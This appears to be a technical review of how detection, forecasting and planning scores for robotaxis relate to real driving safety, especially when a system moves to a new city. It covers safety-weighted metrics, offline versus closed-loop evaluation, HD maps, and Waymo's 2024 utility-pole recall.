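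A perfect detector scores zero, and higher scores are worse. A simplified example replaces the squares with two outcomes, driving on and stopping. Given the true objects, the planner assigns a probability of 0.9 to driving on and 0.1 to stopping. If the detector misses a parked car behind the robotaxi, the plan stays the same and D is zero. If it reports a phantom car in the lane ahead, the probabilities might swap, making D equal to 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76.

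But D is also 1.76 when a stopped car really is blocking the lane and missing it makes the planner drive on when it should stop. D measures how much the plan changes, so it doesn't distinguish a change that leads to a crash from one that leads only to a needless stop.

The results mostly match common sense. Missing close or fast vehicles raised PKL but hardly changed the nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in position, size, heading and speed. The worst error that Philion and colleagues found in a leading detector was a false detection that made the truck ahead seem to be reversing. One of the best-scoring scenes contained several falsely detected pedestrians, which did not matter because the car was waiting at a light.

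The researchers then asked online workers which of two sets of errors in the same scene was more dangerous. In 79% of 730 answers, covering 75 scenes, the workers agreed with PKL rather than the nuScenes score. This shows that PKL is closer than the nuScenes score to a layperson's idea of danger, but the researchers did not check the workers' judgments in driving tests. The 79% is also not a measure of PKL's general accuracy, because the researchers had picked scenes and artificial errors on which the two scores disagreed, and some comments suggested that workers had not understood the task.

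### Measures based on braking, coverage and injury

A learned planner is hard to interpret, so newer measures use physical quantities. Kaul and colleagues calculate how hard the car would have to brake because of each error. For an object at distance R that the car approaches at a constant closing speed Δv, after a delay of 0.3 seconds, the required braking is

a = Δv² / (2 × (R − 0.3 × Δv)).

For a stationary car 60 metres ahead, the required braking is 1.7 m/s² at 50 km/h, which passengers would barely notice, and 8.3 m/s² at 105 km/h, close to the limit of the tyres. A missed object counts as critical if the required braking reaches 4 m/s² at any moment while the detector misses it. A phantom object counts as critical if the speed lost to needless braking, calculated as average braking multiplied by duration, is 2.5 metres per second (9 km/h) or more. A third measure is the steering effort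 needed to avoid the object.

Between 21% and 24% of the missed cars on nuScenes were critical by this rule. But about 90% of those critical cars were outside the robotaxi's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. The method counted them as critical because it ignores lanes and includes oncoming traffic. The remaining critical cars were roughly 2% of all missed cars, or about ten per mile of driving, which is still far too many to be a count of likely crashes. Many of them were visible to the detector at other moments, when a real planner could have reacted.

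Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, instead require the reported box to cover the whole object as seen from the car, and its near side to be no farther away than the object's. A box that is too large or too close passes, but one that leaves part of the object uncovered loses points. They average this score with the nuScenes detection score.

In earlier work, they compared several measures with collision rates in closed-loop simulation. Ignoring sign, the correlation was 0.70 for mAP, 0.81 for the nuScenes score and 0.93 for their combined measure. Squaring the correlations shows that mAP accounts for 49% of the variation in collision rates and the combined measure for 86%. This is the best evidence so far that safety weighting brings a detection score closer to driving outcomes, though it also shows that plain mAP is useful for comparing detectors.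 However, they compared different models and did not test one model in different cities.

They also used a related measure to train the end-to-end model SparseDrive, so that training put more weight on the near side of objects. The share of planned paths that overlapped a recorded road user fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs, while the nuScenes detection score dropped from 52.4 to 51.5. A detector can thus score slightly lower on the usual measure and still support safer plans. This collision rate comes from recordings, so it is weaker evidence than the closed-loop correlation.

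*EPSM* also accounts for likely injury by multiplying an object's criticality by the expected severity of a collision with it. Criticality depends mainly on how soon the collision could happen, and severity is estimated from models of real crashes. The worst error in a scene then counts 16 times as much as an ordinary one, and the second worst counts 4 times as much. The researchers tested the measure on 159 crash scenarios, using a statistical model to imitate a detector. In one scenario, the simulated detector missed a car approaching from the left. As the cars drew closer, EPSM's object safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while a conventional score that combines precision and recall stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. This shows that the measure responds to the kind of error it was designed to detect, but not that vehicles with better-scoring detectors crash less.

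Tanaka and colleagues also propose a version of mAP that rejects any box whose near side is more than half a metre too far away. In their shifting test, this score fell to about 25 whether the misplaced objects were near or distant. Only the near ones harmed the driving, so a measure designed for safety can also overstate the danger.

| Measure | What it weighs | Check against driving outcomes |
|---|---|---|
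| PKL (Philion and colleagues) | Change in the planned positions | None, only human judgement of danger |
| Braking and steering effort (Kaul and colleagues) | Effort needed to avoid the object | None |
| Coverage and distance (Liao and colleagues) | Exposed or too-distant parts of objects | Collision rates in closed-loop simulation |
| Planning-aware mAP (Tanaka and colleagues) | Overestimated distances | Closed-loop simulation with artificial errors |
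| *EPSM* | Time to collision and severity of injury | None |

No one has checked any of these measures against crashes on real roads, and safety standards do not settle which one to use. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) found no common method for deciding whether a car perceives its surroundings well enough. UL 4600, a voluntary safety standard for autonomous products, called for at least the rates of missed and falsely detected objects and left most other choices to manufacturers.

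### From a detection score to a number of crashes

If a safety-weighted score tracks collision rates, it should be possible to turn a drop in the score into a number of crashes. Liao and colleagues attempt the reverse, an estimate of how many crashes better detection would prevent at an intersection. They assume a correlation of −0.8 between score and collisions and use the usual formula for the slope of a regression line:

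change in collisions per point = −0.8 × (standard deviation of collisions) / (standard deviation of scores).

They start from 5.48 collisions a year at an intersection used by human drivers and automated cars. They use the square root of this number, 2.34, as the standard deviation for collisions and assume a standard deviation of 5 points for detection scores. By their formula, each additional point prevents 0.37 collisions a year, so an improvement of 7.5 points prevents 2.8, about half of the total. By the same formula, a drop of 7.5 points in a new city would add 2.8 collisions a year.

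The problem is that the figure of 2.34 describes how much the yearly count would vary by chance if nothing changed, not how much collision rates differ between better and worse detectors. If the intersection had four times as much traffic, the expected number of collisions would be four times as high, but this standard deviation would only double. The same improvement in detection would then be estimated to prevent a quarter of the collisions instead of half, for no physical reason. Liao and colleagues say that the estimate rests on strong assumptions and that closed-loop and field studies should follow. Nobody yet has a sound rule for converting a drop in detection performance into a number of crashes, even with a score that correlates well with simulated collisions.

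### Whether safety weighting would work in a new city

None of these five groups reports training a detector in one city and scoring it in another with a safety-weighted measure, so it is unclear whether such a score would fall as steeply as mAP.

The closest evidence comes from Kaul and colleagues, who used two datasets. On nuScenes, the detection system AB3DMOT caused about 50% more braking for phantom cars than CenterPoint did. On Argoverse 2, which was recorded in other cities, it caused less than half as much as CenterPoint. The datasets also differ in sensors and in how often people labelled the objects, so the cities may not be responsible for the reversal. Still, the detector that makes the fewest harmful errors in an operator's home city may not make the fewest elsewhere.

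The missing experiment could use existing recordings and two versions of a detector that Qian and colleagues have already trained, one on Singapore alone and the other on both cities. Scoring both in Boston by braking effort, and counting only objects in the car's path, would show whether dangerous misses rose as sharply as mAP fell. The drop in mAP would be a fair warning if they did, but a false alarm if the extra errors were badly drawn boxes around parked cars.

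Which detection errors could cause a crash would still depend on the planner. A planner that keeps a long distance and slows down near anything unidentified will avoid crashes that the same errors would cause with a less cautious planner. The choice of planner also affects PKL. If the planner mostly extrapolates the car's current motion, its plan will hardly change with the detector's output, so a bad detector will get a good score. Philion and colleagues also trained their planner on driving in Boston and Singapore, so in a third city its plans might respond to the wrong objects.

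Safety weighting also cannot correct for objects missing from the labels, because every measure in the table treats the labelled boxes as the truth. Suppose a horse-drawn carriage blocks the lane in a city where the labels have no class for it. A detector that misses the carriage matches the labels and gets a perfect PKL, while one that reports it as some kind of vehicle gets one of the worst possible scores, because it makes the planner stop when the plan based on the labels was to drive on. Plain mAP would count the same detection as one false object among thousands, so in this case the safety-weighted score penalises the correct detection more than mAP does.

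## Forecasting errors and why offline scores can misrank driving systems

A robotaxi has to forecast the movements of nearby road users as well as detect them. Like mAP, the displacement error of these forecasts gives harmless and dangerous errors the same weight. A forecast can also change the future it describes, because the robotaxi acts on the forecast and other drivers react to the robotaxi. Detection scores mostly avoid this problem, since a parked car stays where it is whatever the detector outputs.

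### Large harmless errors and small dangerous ones

Suppose the car ahead has moved into an exit lane and the model predicts that it will keep its speed, but it brakes at 3 m/s² on the ramp. After two seconds, the car is 6 metres behind its predicted position. This error makes no difference to a robotaxi that stays on the main road.

Suppose a car is waiting in a side street while the robotaxi approaches at 50 km/h. The model predicts that the car will keep waiting, but it pulls out, accelerating at 1 m/s². After two seconds it is only 2 metres from its predicted position, but its front end is in the robotaxi's lane. With firm braking, the robotaxi needs about 26 metres to stop. If it is 28 metres away when the other car starts to move, it can just stop in time. If the planner relies on the forecast for another half second, the distance shrinks to 21 metres, and the robotaxi needs emergency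 braking to stop in time.

The harmless error is three times as large as the dangerous one. Local habits also affect the two differently, because cars slow down on exit ramps everywhere, but how readily drivers pull out in front of approaching traffic varies from city to city. Suppose one forecast in a thousand is for a car that might pull out, and the model gets 1% of these wrong in the original city and 5% in the new one. If each error is 2 metres, the average displacement error rises by less than a tenth of a millimetre, even though the dangerous error is five times as common.

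Displacement error is also a poor way to judge the robotaxi's own planned path. Aich and colleagues point out that merging into the left lane or the right lane can have the same error, even if one merge leads to a collision with a car in that lane.

### The dynamics gap

Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, studied what happens when a forecast influences the traffic it is meant to predict. In simplified form, two things happen at every moment:

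car's next position = F(current traffic, forecast)

other road users' next positions = G(current traffic, including the car)

F stands for the planner and G for the way other people drive. The forecast appears only in the formula for the car. But one step later, the car's new position is part of the current traffic, so other road users respond to a situation the forecast helped create. In a recording, the car always moves to the human driver's recorded position, whatever the forecast was, so other road users never respond to what the robotaxi would have done. Tran and colleagues call this difference the dynamics gap.

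Suppose a robotaxi needs to merge in front of another car. If its model predicts that the other driver will slow down, the planner merges and she brakes. If the model predicts that she will keep her speed, the planner waits and she drives on. Either forecast would come true, but if the human driver in the robotaxi's position waited in the recording, only the second counts as correct. The recording also cannot show whether the other driver would have closed the gap if the car had tried to merge, which is the most important thing for the planner to predict in a city where drivers rarely let others in.

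To measure the effect, Tran and colleagues used SUMMIT, a simulator that fills streets from real maps with dense traffic that reacts to the car. They selected ten forecasting models, ranging from a rule that assumes everyone keeps a constant velocity to large neural networks. Two were too slow to drive with, so they tested the other eight, each with two planners. RVO is a simple planner that chooses a speed at which the car avoids the predicted paths. DESPOT plans further ahead and accounts for possible errors in the forecasts. Both planners controlled only the car's speed along a fixed 50-metre route. In each test, they ran each model in 50 scenarios.

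The driving score was the average of scores for safety, speed and smoothness. Because DESPOT rarely collided with anything, the safety score counted moments when another road user was less than a metre away. The researchers also scored the models on nearly 60,000 recorded scenarios from the same simulator, so a change of location cannot explain the differences between the two kinds of test.

The table shows the correlations between forecasting error and driving score, calculated from the published changes in correlation. A value of −1 would be ideal because smaller errors would then always go with better driving.

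| Forecasting error | RVO planner | DESPOT planner |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on recordings | 0.00 | +0.65 |
| Error of the best of several predicted paths, on recordings | −0.70 | +0.20 |
| Average error while driving | −0.77 | −0.51 |

With DESPOT, the models that had larger errors on recordings tended to drive better. When the errors were measured while the models were driving, the models with smaller errors tended to drive better. Tran and colleagues conclude that the dynamics gap accounts for 77% of the mismatch between error and driving with RVO and 70% with DESPOT. By the same calculation, counting only the best predicted path removes 70% of the mismatch with RVO, so the percentages for different causes can add up to more than 100%.

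Operators also can't use the error measured while driving to avoid driving tests, because they can obtain it only by letting the model drive. Since this error and the driving score come from the same runs, some of the correlation may arise because poor driving increases forecasting error. For example, a robotaxi that brakes erratically makes the people around it harder to predict.

Computing time was another reason accurate models drove badly. DESPOT needs many forecasts for each decision, so a slow model leaves it less time to search for a good plan. When the simulator ran in real time, the constant-velocity rule scored 0.753 for driving and a neural network called HiVT scored 0.616. With thirty times as much computing time, the rule scored 0.761 and HiVT scored 0.753. Nearly all of HiVT's disadvantage came from its slowness, which displacement error doesn't measure. This omission matters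 less when an operator compares one model in two cities, because the model takes about the same time in both.

### How well offline scores rank driving models

Concern that offline scores misrank driving models predates today's planners. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models to steer from camera images in one simulated town, then tested them in another town, in weather the models had not seen. The correlation between squared steering error and the share of trips completed was only 0.39 in absolute value. It rose to 0.77 when the recordings also included views from two side-facing cameras. Those views resemble what a car sees after it has drifted off course, so they show whether a model can recover.

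The correlation is low partly because Codevilla and colleagues left out the half of the models with the largest errors before calculating it. They published detailed results for 15 distinct models, including some very poor ones, and among these the rank correlation between steering error and completed trips in the new town is about 0.8. Steering error could evidently separate very poor models from decent ones, but it was much less useful for choosing among the decent ones.

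A newer approach scores plans on safety and progress instead of displacement error. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* combined published results from two tests. NAVSIM, the open-loop test, scores a four-second plan against recorded traffic on collisions, staying on the road, safety margin, progress and comfort. Bench2Drive, the closed-loop test, has the model drive 220 short routes in a simulator where other road users react. Across the eight driving methods with results in both, the composite NAVSIM score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Bench2Drive results.

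Displacement error did far worse. The study reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and driving score across seven methods, which is not statistically significant. The seven pairs of numbers printed in the study give −0.14, or +0.37 without the method with the largest error. Seven methods are too few to show whether displacement error is useless or moderately useful for ranking methods.

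The parts of the composite score differ widely in how well they track closed-loop driving.

| Open-loop score | Range among the eight methods | Rank correlation with closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | 83.4–93.5 | 0.90 |
| Progress | 78.7–91.3 | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable surface | 91.9–99.0 | 0.71 |
| Safety margin (time to collision) | 92.9–97.2 | 0.59 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 97.8–99.5 | 0.45 |

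The collision mark predicts driving worst, probably because of a ceiling effect. The methods all score so close to 100 that the mark can hardly rank them, however important collisions are. Two methods with collision marks of 98.3 and 98.6 differ by about three scenes in a thousand, which could easily be chance. Among the four individual marks in the table, the correlation with driving falls as the range of scores narrows, as one would expect from a ceiling effect.

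One unusual method, SafeDrive, also lowers the correlation. It had the best scores for collisions, drivable surface and safety margin, but only the fifth-best closed-loop score. Without it, the correlation for the collision score rises from 0.45 to about 0.67. The study attributes SafeDrive's low rank to penalties for driving too slowly. But according to the same study, the closed-loop test used for these comparisons leaves such penalties out of the driving score and relaxes the time limit, so slowness may explain less of the result than the study suggests.

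Eight methods are enough to show that the composite score contains information about how well a method drives, since the rough 95% confidence interval for its correlation is 0.5 to 0.98. For the collision mark, the interval is about −0.4 to 0.9, which is too wide to show that this mark is a worse predictor than the others. A single method's closed-loop score also varies by about 5 points from run to run, which is more than the gap between some adjacent methods in the ranking.

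Even a perfect correlation with this closed-loop score would not show a correlation with safety. The score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction, which is 0.60 for hitting another vehicle. A car that hits another vehicle and finishes the route therefore gets 60 points, while one that stops safely halfway gets 50, although the safe stop is clearly better for a robotaxi passenger.

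### Giving more weight to errors where the model is unsure

Aich and colleagues tried to improve offline scores without using labels for other road users. They run a model several times on the same input, each time switching off random parts of the network, and measure how much its outputs vary. Each error then counts in proportion to

(variance of the outputs)^γ × (size of the error),

where γ sets how strongly the variance matters. An error on a straight, familiar road counts little if the model gives nearly the same answer each time. The same error at a confusing junction counts more.

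The researchers tested the measure on 82 variants of a driving model in simulation. Its correlation with the closed-loop driving score was 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier measure. The improvement is modest, and the formula includes weights that the researchers optimised, so it may not carry over fully to other models.

The measure could help an operator find recordings worth examining before launch in a new city, because unfamiliar streets should make the model's outputs vary more. But it would give little weight to an error that the model makes on every run. For example, if drivers in the model's home city always yield in a certain situation, every run may wrongly predict that drivers in the new city will yield too.

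Aich and colleagues also tested the weighted error outside simulation, but only on small robot vehicles. Indoors, where a robot faced traffic lights and mechanical toys that crossed its path, the weighted error tracked driving performance better than the ordinary measures did. Outdoors, a remote-controlled model car fitted with a camera and computer drove a route with five turns and three pedestrians, and ordinary error had a higher correlation with the driving score than the weighted error did. Neither test provides much evidence about a full-sized robotaxi in traffic.

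### A planner with larger errors and fewer collisions

Training can move path error and collisions in opposite directions. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) altered ordinary nuScenes recordings so that another vehicle was on a collision course with the car or blocked its way. For each scene, they generated a path that avoided the collision by braking or swerving. They then trained two existing planners further on a mix of these scenes and ordinary driving, and tested each version of each planner in 2,000 dangerous situations in a separate closed-loop simulator.

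| | SparseDrive before | SparseDrive after | UniAD before | UniAD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path error at 3 seconds, altered scenes | 1.97 m | 2.39 m | 16.77 m | 1.99 m |
| Path error at 3 seconds, ordinary recordings | 0.95 m | 1.62 m | 1.77 m | 1.73 m |
| Collisions in closed-loop simulation | 52.7% | 28.2% | 66.7% | 65.2% |

After the training, SparseDrive's path error increased on both kinds of recording, but it collided about half as often. UniAD's path error in the altered scenes fell by 88%, but its collisions barely decreased. Judged by path error alone, the training would have seemed to hurt SparseDrive and help UniAD.

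A plausible reason is that there is often more than one way to avoid a collision. If the reference path swerves left and the planner brakes in time, the error is large even though the car avoids the collision. A planner can also learn to copy the reference path closely and still fail in closed-loop driving, where its small errors add up. Even the check for overlap between planned paths and other road users was misleading. In the altered scenes, the overlap rate at three seconds fell more for UniAD (from 9.64% to 3.63%) than for SparseDrive (from 10.82% to 7.69%).

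The size of SparseDrive's gain is less certain than its direction. Theocharous and colleagues chose the version from the second of five rounds of training because it did best in closed-loop driving, and choosing this way tends to exaggerate an improvement. The simulator also tests only dangerous situations. On recordings of ordinary driving, SparseDrive's overlap rate at three seconds rose from 0.23% to 0.34%, so the planner may have become better in emergencies and slightly worse the rest of the time. An operator would need to know how often each situation occurs to tell whether the change reduces crashes.

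### When offline error and driving improve together

The best evidence in favour of offline scores comes from Waymo. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 models of one design on 447,000 hours of driving by the company's safety drivers. The models differed in size and in the amount of computation used for training. With more computation, displacement error fell. To see whether driving improved too, the researchers adapted models from this series to follow a route and ran them in 30-second simulations, in which some of the other road users reacted. The number of failed scenarios followed the curve

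failures = a × C^b + K,

where C is the amount of training computation, b is negative, and K is the number of failures that would remain however much computation they added. A smaller offline error therefore went with fewer failures.

Baniodeh and colleagues argue that earlier studies found weak correlations because they compared models with different designs, sizes and training goals. They also adjusted every model to be about equally assertive, so that driving slowly would not by itself improve or worsen a model's results. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving (2026)* found a similar pattern as training data grew, with results on recorded driving and in simulation both improving along power laws in most cases.

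Offline scores and driving results can still disagree when the models share a design. Extra training left SparseDrive nearly the same model, yet its path error and its collisions moved in opposite directions. This may be because the training used dangerous scenes to teach SparseDrive something that human drivers seldom do in recordings, whereas more computation made Waymo's models better at the same task of imitating human drivers. In the Waymo result, a scenario could also count as failed without a collision, if the car made much more or much less progress than the human driver. This measure rewards similarity to human driving, as displacement error does, which makes it easier for the two to agree.

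### Comparing models is not the same as comparing cities

These studies mostly compare several models in one setting to find which drives best. An operator expanding to a new city has one driving system and wants to know where it will drive worse. An offline score could be poor at ranking models but good at predicting where one system will drive worse, or the reverse.

The 2018 experiment by Codevilla and colleagues provides some evidence on the second task, as does the nuPlan location test, because both scored the same models in a familiar and an unfamiliar place. All 15 models with detailed results had higher steering error and completed a smaller share of trips in the new town. The rise in error therefore correctly indicated that driving would get worse, but it was a poor guide to how much worse. Two models had the same squared error in the new town, 0.0066, but one completed 4% of its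 trips there and the other 56%. In the familiar town, they had completed 84% and 92%. Each percentage is based on 25 trips, but chance cannot plausibly explain the difference between one completed trip and 14. The new town also had different weather, so the change of place was not the only cause of the drop in completed trips.

Offline scores may be better at comparing cities than models. The design, the computing time and the assertiveness of the planner stay the same from city to city, so they can't distort the ranking as they do between models.

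But the recordings differ between cities, which introduces another distortion. Suppose a model misjudges every car's speed by 5%. After three seconds, the error is 3 metres for a car travelling at 72 km/h but only 1.2 metres for one at 29 km/h. A ranking of cities by displacement error therefore partly reflects their speed limits. A city with wide, fast roads will have a larger error than a dense city centre, even if the model is equally good in both and the dense centre has far more pedestrians at risk.

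As in the zero-shot driving tests, comparison with a locally trained model would help, because both models would face the same speeds.

That comparison would still leave the dynamics gap, which can differ between cities. In the merging example, the same forecast leads to a smooth merge in a city where drivers make room and a near miss in one where they close the gap. If human drivers in both cities usually wait for a larger gap, the recordings may look alike and the displacement error could be the same, so the difference would appear only when the robotaxi tried to merge.

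## What a map of the new city corrects and what it hides

The zero-shot tests of camera-based models in the previous sections ran without a stored map of the new city, but a robotaxi such as Waymo's has one before its first driverless trip. A map can remove much of the problem if a model plans badly in Singapore because it misjudges where the lanes run, but it won't help much if the model fails to detect pedestrians. The map can also be wrong, and tests without a map don't measure how the car would behave in that case.

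### What a detailed map contains

High-definition (HD) maps describe streets lane by lane. *Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021) lists what the public ones contain, including lane boundaries, the connections between lanes, speed limits, crosswalks, traffic lights, and stop signs matched to the lanes they apply to. Each item removes or limits a different error. A planner can use the mapped lanes to keep the car on legal paths and to plan beyond the range of its sensors.

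| Map item | Error it removes or limits | What the car still has to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Lanes and their directions | Driving in an oncoming lane | Cones, parked vehicles, drivers who ignore the lanes |
| Kerbs and other road edges | Planning a path off the road | Objects inside the edges |
| Stop lines and crosswalks | Stopping in the wrong place | People crossing |
| Positions of traffic lights | Overlooking a light, or obeying one meant for another lane | The colour of the light |
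| Speed limits | Misreading or missing a permanent sign | Temporary limits |
| Permitted turns | Turning where it is forbidden | New signs, police directing traffic |

If the map shows a traffic light at a junction and the detector finds none, the software can treat this as a fault and slow down. Without the map, it could not tell a missed light from a junction that has no lights. But even a perfect map cannot stop a car from mistaking a red light for green, because the car has to read the current color from the live signal. Cars also have to detect and read temporary signs for themselves. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026.

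Maps also make forecasts more accurate by limiting them to plausible paths, according to the survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025). If the lane ahead only turns right, the model can discard the forecast that the car in it will go straight on. Discarding that forecast is a mistake when the driver goes straight on anyway, and in a city where many drivers do so, the map makes the forecasts worse.

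### Practising on the new city's map

A planner can have the right map of a city and still drive badly because it has never learned to drive on streets like that city's. In the city-transfer experiment by Wang and colleagues, the Boston policy received the nearby lanes and road edges from Singapore's map but still left the road in more than a third of its zero-shot runs.

The NOMAD method uses the map to build a simulation for training the driving policy. A program places vehicles at random on the mapped lanes and gives each one a destination, using only rough figures for local speeds and traffic density. The same policy drives all of them. It gains 1 point for reaching a destination and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. A further penalty keeps it close to the human-like driving it learned in Boston. The training uses no recordings of people driving in Singapore.

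After a billion steps of practice, failures in Singapore fell from 57.7% to 7.7% of runs, road departures from 36.0% to 0.9%, and collisions from 3.9% to 0.7%. Fewer road departures accounted for about 70% of the improvement. After practising on Boston's map, the Singapore policy failed in 13.6% of runs and collided in 2.6%.

To find out whether the map or the extra practice was responsible, Wang and colleagues let the Boston policy practise on Boston's streets instead, then tested it in Singapore. The practice helped, but the policy's success rate levelled off far below NOMAD's. The comparison is imperfect because the Boston practice started from recorded traffic and NOMAD's from generated traffic, but most of the benefit evidently came from Singapore's road layout. Adding 3,200 recordings of human driving in Singapore improved the results only modestly.

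All of these tests ran in simulation, and the policy received the positions of nearby vehicles directly instead of having to perceive them. The simulator's roads came from the map, so a kerb missing from the map would also have been missing from the simulated street. When only one vehicle followed the policy and the others repeated their recorded movements, success rates were lower, though still well above the zero-shot results. Wang and colleagues warn that the policy may fail with imperfect maps or unfamiliar local conventions, and they do not claim that it is ready for use on real roads.

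### Planning with and without knowledge of the place

In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) measured how much a planner gains from knowing a place. They replaced the camera images in DrivoR, an end-to-end model, with stored encodings of camera images from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot. These memories hold the road layout and perhaps how crowded the place usually is, but nothing about the current traffic. The researchers scored the model on NAVSIM, an open-loop test. Every version also received the car's speed, acceleration and route command.

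| What the model received | Overall score | Staying on the drivable surface | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live camera images | 93.7 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 90.0 |
| Memories of the place | 91.1 | 98.5 | 98.3 | 86.0 |
| Neither | 72.9 | 85.6 | 96.1 | 62.8 |

The memories recovered 97% of the points the model had lost for leaving the drivable surface and, surprisingly, about three quarters of those lost for collisions, even though the model could not see other cars. Löwens and colleagues explain that it drove more cautiously where traffic was likely. Its starting speed and braking also indicated what the human driver was reacting to. Driving from memory lowered the scores much more in two closed-loop tests, Bench2Drive and RealEngine.

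A score like NAVSIM's therefore depends heavily on knowing the road layout. If the score falls in a new city, layout errors that a map would correct could cause much of the drop. However, when Löwens and colleagues tested camera-based models on separate geographical areas, they found no evidence that the models had memorised their training locations. The models probably infer much of the layout from live images, so a map would correct fewer errors.

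The usual collision rate also misses errors about the road layout. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that the standard nuScenes rate ignores road edges, so a plan that runs over a kerb can score zero collisions. The planner VAD crossed a mapped road boundary in 1.92% of cases, and in 1.44% after the researchers added cues about lane structure. In *UncAD* (2025), VAD's plans conflicted with the edge of the drivable area in 1.39% of cases and with another road user in only 0.23%. A planner with a correct HD map could reject any path that crosses a road edge, preventing the more common error without better detection.

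### Maps that the car draws while driving

Some systems draw their own map from live sensor data. *Using Language and Road Manuals to Inform Map Reconstruction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) summarises two earlier studies that trained a forecasting model on nuScenes, once with the HD map and once with maps drawn live. The forecasts were nearly as good with one live-mapping method as with the HD map, and better with another. This is evidence that forecasting doesn't need a stored map. But the live-mapping models were also trained on nuScenes, so the result doesn't show how well they would map the streets of a new city.

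*Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction* (2025) found that the effect of an uncertain live map on a vehicle's forecast depends on how that vehicle is moving. When *UncAD* gave planners an estimate of this uncertainty, the VAD planner's conflicts with the drivable area fell from 1.39% to 0.80%, and its collision rate fell from 0.23% to 0.17%. Live maps can also flicker. In an example from *Stability Under Scrutiny* (2025), a flickering map element made the planner steer right to overtake. A stored map doesn't flicker, and it includes the lanes hidden behind a truck.

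### When the street and the map disagree

A stored map becomes outdated when someone repaints a road. Lambert and Hays used five months of driving by an automated fleet in six US cities to estimate how often this happens. They divided the streets into squares of 30 by 30 metres and counted permanent changes to lanes or crosswalks. About 7 in 1,000 squares changed in Pittsburgh, but only 0.7 in 1,000 in Palo Alto. A map of the same age would therefore contain about ten times as many of these errors in Pittsburgh as in Palo Alto, a difference that a detection score would not reflect.

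Lambert and Hays estimate that a car has about a 5.5 in 100,000 chance of being in a changed square at any given time. A mile of road crosses about 54 squares, so a car would meet roughly 3,000 changed squares per million miles. That is hundreds of times the rate of injury crashes among human drivers, so nearly all of these encounters must be harmless. The estimate dates from 2021 or earlier, and an operator that updates its map faster would meet fewer changed squares. It also excludes construction and road closures, which they say are far more frequent than permanent changes and which they would leave to live detection.

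How much an outdated map harms a model depends partly on how much is missing. *NavMapFusion* (2025) describes a model that draws lanes from sensor data with the help of an ordinary navigation map. When the researchers deleted more than 70% of the navigation map's lines, the model drew worse maps than it did without one. It sometimes left out parts of the road that the sensors could detect, because the navigation map did not include them. The lane-guidance model in *Online Navigation Refinement* (2025) was less affected when 30% of the lines were missing, and its two scores fell only from 78.3 to 75.5 and from 44.8 to 43.1.

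A correct map can also cause errors if the car's estimate of its own position or heading is wrong. With a heading error of 2.5 degrees, a lane line 40 metres ahead appears 1.75 metres out of place, about half a lane's width. *D2HDMap* (2026) reports that small, realistic position errors can make a model's results collapse if it was not trained with such errors, while the results of a version trained with them declined gradually. All three studies scored lane maps or lane guidance rather than driving, so they show how dependent a model can become on its stored map but not how often this would cause a crash.

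### The utility pole in Phoenix

On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car drove down an alley in Phoenix to pick up a passenger. Utility poles lined the alley at street level, inside yellow lines, according to The Drive's *waymo recalls robotaxis to give telephone poles a higher damage score* (2024). While pulling over, the car hit one at 8 miles per hour, the speed given in a crash report to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled all 672 of its cars that could operate without a driver.

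In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company explains that such a collision could occur only if four conditions held together:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface.
2. The perception software gave the pole a low damage score.
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over next to it.
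4. There was no other object near the pole that the car would have avoided anyway.

The report does not define the damage score, but judging by its name, it probably estimates the harm from hitting an object. A car can drive over a plastic bag, so it makes sense for a planner not to brake for everything. The software gave the pole a score, so it had detected the pole but misjudged it. At 8 miles per hour, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes firmly stops in about 3 metres, so the robotaxi could easily have avoided the pole if the software had treated it as an obstacle.

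Either a correct map or a correct damage score would probably have prevented the crash. A hard edge on the map would have kept the car away from the pole whatever the pole's damage score. A high damage score would have made the planner avoid the pole even though the map showed free space. Waymo changed both, finishing the software update on June 3 and moving all affected cars to the new map by June 6. The company's specifications called for a hard edge near such poles, and The Robot Report confirms that the map of the alley had lacked one.

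A blog post on vehicle safety, *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), suggests that the car could have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that it crashed because it pulled over in a supposedly safe area that contained a pole. The post also raises the question of how a low damage score for utility poles got through reviews, simulation and road testing. The recall covers software and maps going back to March 2022, so the fault may have gone unnoticed for two years.

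A drop in mAP would not have given any warning, because utility poles are not among the ten nuScenes classes, and a test that included them would have counted this one as correctly detected. The risk can still vary a lot between cities. If a fleet pulled over next to 1,000 poles without a mapped edge in every million miles, and its software misjudged one in a thousand, it would hit one pole per million miles. In a city with five times as many such poles, it would hit five with the same detection software.

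### Driving without a detailed map

Wayve, a British company that develops end-to-end driving software, doesn't use stored HD maps, so its cars can't be misled by an outdated one, and the company doesn't have to map each city before driving there. Wayve told City AM that London has 20 times as much "dynamic construction" as San Francisco. City AM gives no method for the comparison, but if it is even roughly right, a stored map of London would need constant correction.

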